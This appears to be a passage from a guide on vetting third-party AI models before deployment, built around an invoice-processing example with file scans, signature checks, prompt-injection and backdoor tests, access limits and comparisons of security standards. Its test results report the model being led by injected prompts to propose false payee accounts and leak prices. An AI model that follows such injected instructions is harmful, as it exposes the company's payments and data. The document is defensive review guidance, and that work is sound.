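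| Examine the files in isolation | Can loading them do harm? | A scan that covers every format, then a first loading on a sealed machine | Harmful code, or code that nobody can read | Security team |
| Test behaviour | Does the model do the job and resist attack? | Results from the company's own documents and attacks | A working trigger, or a failure that no safeguard can contain | Engineers |
| Assess the supplier | Will it report problems and fix them? | Audit reports, contract terms, documented answers | No commitment to report break-ins | Purchasing and legal staff |
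| Set access limits | What is the least access that still allows the work? | Forbidden actions that someone tried and the enforcement point blocked | Limits so tight that the model is useless | Security team and the owners of the data |
| Decide | Can the company tolerate the harm that remains? | The results of all the checks | The person who would bear the loss refuses it | Manager who answers for losses |
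| Record | Could someone else repeat the checks? | Hashes, results, reasons and an expiry date | Missing entries, which delay the approval | Security team |

For a hosted model, the company replaces the file examination with a test of whether the address serves the named model.

In a small company one person may do several of these jobs, but whoever asked for the model shouldn't approve it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, similarly tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) to confirm that the people who manage AI systems don't influence assessments of those systems.

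### Why the order matters

Reviewers check the model's origin and files before testing its behaviour because a harmful file can do damage as soon as a program loads it. They also hash the files at this stage to tie every later result to one set of files.

The threat model comes before the tests so that the company can set its limits before seeing any results. A team that has spent a week on a model and then finds six leaks in 300 attacks will be tempted to decide that six is acceptable.

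A sensible order also saves some time. Suppose the file checks take one day and reject 10% of candidates, while the behaviour tests take seven days and reject 20%. Checking the files first takes 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 days on average, while testing behaviour first takes 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 7.8 days. If the checks reject models independently of one another, you can find the fastest order on average by dividing each check's duration by its chance of rejecting a model, then running the checks from lowest result to highest. The saving here is only half a day, so safety is the better reason for checking the files first.

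The company should send the supplier its questions on the first day, because replies can take weeks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to discuss security with suppliers early and to understand who is responsible for what. The company can assess the supplier after the tests, when it can compare the supplier's answers with its own results. If the supplier reports that 2% of prompt injections succeed and the company measures 10%, the company should find out why the figures differ before it decides.

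Access limits come near the end because they depend on the test results. They also change the application, so the engineers have to repeat the attacks with the limits in place.

### The completed record for the invoice model

The accounts department asked for a model that would prepare payments and release those under $500 by itself. The company granted only part of that request.

| Field | Entry |
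|---|---|
| Version | Release 2.1, which the company compressed to 8 bits, with the supplier's template and the company's sixth set of instructions |
| Origin | Valid signature on the original files, from the identity named in the contract; the company signed the compressed copy |
| Files | Safetensors, with no Python code; the scan and the isolated loading found nothing |
| Accuracy | 22 of 5,000 past amounts misread (0.44%), against a limit of 0.5% |
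| Diverted payments | None in 300 attacks; the model proposed a false account in seven, but the software used the account in the database |
| Leaked prices | Failed: invented prices appeared in the message to the payee in 6 of 300 attacks, against a limit of none |
| Backdoor search | No trigger found, which is weak evidence |
| Supplier | Named the staff who can change the weights and promised to report break-ins; would not list its training data |
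| Access limits | Read-only queries about one supplier at a time; account number from the database; amount compared with the order; fixed wording for messages |
| Decision | Approved for preparing payments, which a clerk releases; refused for releasing payments |
| Accepted risk | Bills without an order; owner: finance director; expires 31 March 2027 |
| Approval ends | 30 June 2027, or earlier if an event listed below occurs |
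| Fallback | Release 2.0, with its files and settings |

The review continued after the failed check because the company could keep the prices from getting out. It replaced the model's messages to payees with fixed wording, and the engineers repeated all 300 attacks. The model still wrote some of the prices, but the software discarded its text, so none left the company. The entry is still marked "failed" as a reminder of why the fixed wording is there.

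The accepted risk concerns about 600 of the 20,000 monthly invoices, such as electricity bills, that have no purchase order to check the amount against. Only the clerk can catch an error in these. At the measured rate, the model would misread 2.6 of them a month. If the clerk misses one error in ten and each miss costs $300, the expected loss is about $80 a month. That figure leaves out backdoors, whose likelihood the company can't estimate. The finance director accepts the risk until the end of March, by which time the purchasing department is due to create orders for these invoices. If it hasn't, the model stops receiving them unless the director accepts the risk again.

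The company refused to let the model release payments because it had no evidence yet on how well the order comparison works in daily use. The accounts department can ask again after three months, using the clerk's corrections as evidence.

The following events reopen the decision:

- Someone changes the version, its configuration or the tools it can use.
- The department wants to give the model new data, users or permissions.
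- Someone removes a safeguard that the decision relied on, such as the order comparison.
- A wrong payment or a leak gets past the safeguards.
- Researchers publish a serious new attack on this kind of application.
- The supplier changes hands or stops fixing the model.

### Decision rules and exceptions

Some results should rule out a model, however strong the business case. Harmful code, a working backdoor trigger or an unexplained signature failure suggests that somebody may have tampered with the files, and the reviewers can't know what else that person did.

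Other failures can have exceptions if each exception has a written reason, an owner who would bear the loss, a safeguard that reduces the harm and an end date. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to ask whether a company has a formal process for accepting risk when it postpones a fix. It also wants the manager of the business area to sign off before a new AI feature goes into use.

The company should count its exceptions too. If half of all approvals need one, either the limits are unrealistic or managers are ignoring them.

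### A short review for public text

A model that only summarises published press releases for staff to read needs much less work. One person can write the request and a few-line threat model in an hour. The main threats are harmful files and false summaries.

The origin and file checks stay the same, because harmful code can steal passwords from a server whatever the model is for. The reviewer then compares 50 summaries with their originals and confirms that the machine can't reach the internet or the company's systems. A search for backdoors wouldn't be worth the effort, since a planted trigger could at worst produce a false summary of a text that anyone can look up. The reviewer can also skip the supplier questionnaire, because the supplier receives no data.

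This review might take a day, compared with 15 days for the invoice model. The record still has to state that the approval covers only public text, so that nobody later takes it as permission to connect this model to payments.

### What existing schemes require of a buyer

OWASP recommends at least level 2 of its AI Security Verification Standard 1.0 for most systems in real use. That level suits systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, such as the invoice model. The press-release model, a low-risk internal tool, could stay at level 1. OWASP suggests citing specific requirements when evaluating suppliers and third-party models, but says the standard contains no method for assessing risk, so the buyer has to supply its own threat model.

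Even level 1 can be demanding. In a pre-release version of its chapter on model changes, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, OWASP includes signed model files and safety tests with defined pass marks in level 1. If the publisher hasn't signed the model, the buyer would have to sign the reviewed copy.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix covers far more ground. The current version, 1.1, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). For a buyer's own copy of a model, the matrix requires hash checks at least once a year and whenever the model changes hands, and signature checks each time it is loaded from storage. For scanning, though, the guidelines for buyers concentrate on whether the provider scans its files, which an auditor checks through contracts,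 certificates and questionnaires. Some of these guidelines are plainly meant for companies that sell applications, so a buyer has to work out which ones apply.

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' security, requires those companies to document, test and approve every change of model before deployment. When they upgrade an external model, they must also obtain and read the release notes. The requirement applies wherever the model came from, but doesn't specify which tests to run.

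In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It has also been drafting versions of its security control catalogue for particular uses, such as AI agents. Both are voluntary for private companies, and a buyer should look for later versions before citing either.

| Scheme | Main demand on the buyer | What the buyer has to settle |
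|---|---|---|
| OWASP's standard | Meet testable technical requirements at a chosen level | Which risks matter, and the pass marks |
| Cloud Security Alliance's matrix | Vet suppliers, check hashes and signatures, record accepted risks | Which of the 247 objectives apply |
| HITRUST's requirement on model changes | Document, test and approve every change | What to test, and what counts as a pass |
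| NIST's drafts | None that binds private companies | How far to follow them |

A buyer that tries to follow all of these schemes will meet conflicting terms. GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) reports that OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI and others formed a group called MOSAIC in April 2026 to coordinate their work. One of its first tasks is to agree on how to define basic words such as "risk". Until it does, a small buyer would do better to choose one scheme and use the others for ideas.

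### Legal duties

Legal duties depend on the country and the industry. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their models and tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits. Many free open-source models are exempt, so a company that uses an open-weight model may have no right to that information.

The buyer's duties under the Act depend mostly on the use. Once the rules for high-risk uses take effect, a buyer that uses a system to screen job applicants, for example, will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs. A buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties. Preparing supplier payments isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

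Other laws may affect the invoice company sooner. Under EU data protection law, a company that decides why and how to process personal data remains responsible for that data and needs a contract with any host that processes it on the company's behalf. EU banks and insurers must also keep a register of their technology suppliers.

### GitLab's timetable

GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, publishes its procedure for evaluating models. It aims to finish within five working days for an existing vendor and 15 for a new one. It measures its performance only on open-source models, because it can't control how quickly other providers answer.

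In practice, the process takes longer when the host is new. GitLab's legal department must register the host as a company that processes customer data, which involves 30 days' notice, before any customer-facing feature on GitLab's website can use it, even if the model gets a perfect test result on the fifth day.

For urgent requests, GitLab has a five-day route that is open only to open-source models:

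1. On the first two days, the team runs a basic quality check with a fixed set of prompts and reviews the legal terms.
2. On the third and fourth, it runs its existing benchmarks and assesses how well the model would scale and fit into the product.
3. On the fifth, it writes up the results, and the people involved decide whether to go ahead.

The department that wants the model accepts the risk that legal staff will reject it after it has passed the technical tests. The department also prepares the test data for its own feature, while a validation team does the technical evaluation.

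The reports cover speed, cost, quality and legal approval. GitLab's procedure lists no file scans, signature checks or tests with hidden instructions, although GitLab may do these separately. GitLab's urgent route is also meant for competitive opportunities and deadlines, whereas the invoice company's emergency approval is for security fixes. A buyer who copied GitLab's timetable would need to add days for the missing checks.

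### Whether reviews work

The best evidence for a complete review would compare incident rates at companies that review models with those at similar companies that don't. OWASP's standard, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines and HITRUST's requirement include no such comparison, and GitLab's deadlines are targets rather than measured times. None of the four gives a figure for how often two reviewers reach the same decision. The case for a complete review therefore rests on evidence about its parts, such as the scanners and attack tests.

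Some evidence supports the step that sets access limits. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) ranks "excessive agency", meaning more power to act than the task requires, third in its new list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says that this is the first edition to weigh experts' rankings against a large body of incident data, and that the two agree most clearly on this risk. This suggests that excessive permissions do cause incidents, but it doesn't show how many a review would prevent.

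In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of more than 900 security leaders, over 80% of organisations that missed a 24-hour deadline for fixing software reported incidents involving known flaws. The survey is of limited use here because it was about software fixes, and the figure means little without the rate among organisations that met the deadline.

The invoice company can collect better evidence about its own reviews. To measure agreement, two reviewers could judge the same 20 requests separately. Suppose they both approve 12, both refuse three and disagree on five. They agree on 75%, which sounds good. But if one approves 14 in total and the other 15, they would agree on 60% by chance alone:

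0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for matches expected by chance. Here it is (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The company should look at the five disputed requests, which probably show where its rules are vague.

To measure how often reviewers catch faults, the security team can occasionally submit a model with a planted fault, such as an altered chat template, without telling them. The company learns more about its review from the share they miss, such as three in ten, than from any certificate.

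The company can also compare the review's cost with its benefit. Suppose the 15-day review costs $9,000. In the leak test, 2% of attacks exposed prices. Under the threat model, there are 20 such attacks a month, and each success costs $5,000. The fixed wording prevents an expected loss of $2,000 a month, which would pay for the review in less than five months. These figures are still invented. If a review finds nothing, it may have been unnecessary or it may have missed something.

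### Paperwork and unapproved tools

Checklists can reward companies for having documents instead of secure systems. Risk Ledger, which runs a service for assessing suppliers, asks in its questionnaire whether a company has a formal process for managing changes to AI models. A company that answers "yes" uploads or describes the process, which it could have written last week and never followed.

HITRUST assessors check a sample of past changes for records of testing and approval, and check whether the company measures how many models changed without documentation. But an easy test produces the same kind of record as a hard one. Beard argues in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that governance documents don't prove that controls work, and recommends technical testing. His point is sound, although his employer, LRQA, sells that testing. The Cloud Security Alliance tells buyers to require documented evidence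 from suppliers rather than rely on the suppliers' assurances, but it accepts certificates as evidence, and those may not cover the model.

The invoice company can avoid empty paperwork by writing down, for every check, a result that would fail it. "Supplier must report a break-in within 72 hours" has such a result, unlike "Reviewed supplier's security." The company should drop any check whose result could not change the decision.

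Speed targets can distort a review too. GitLab judges its procedure mainly by turnaround time, and a reviewer who approved everything on the first day would score very well on that measure. The company should report review times along with the share of planted faults that reviewers caught.

A slow, thorough review can catch fewer bad models than a faster, less thorough one if the delay leads more staff to bypass it. Dalmet (2026), in *A Zero Trust Approach to AI Asset Inventory*, describes staff who connect to outside AI services or download models on their own, bypassing the usual checks. He gives no figures on how common this is or how often delays cause it. Suppose bad models are equally common among the models staff submit for review and those they don't. A review that catches 90% of the bad models submitted, but is bypassed for 40% of all models, catches 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all bad models.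 A faster review that catches 75% and is bypassed for only 10% catches 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5%.

A one-day route for low-risk uses removes much of the temptation to bypass the review. The company can also keep an approved model ready for work with public text, so that an employee with a deadline tomorrow has something to use. To find what staff have already installed, Dalmet recommends searching records that zero-trust systems already keep, including requests for keys to AI services, traffic to outside models and lists of software on employees' laptops.

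When the company finds an unapproved tool, it should immediately cut off the tool's access to sensitive data and ask the employee what they needed the tool for. If the company blocks the tool without offering a replacement, the employee may move the work to a personal phone, where the company will have no record of it.
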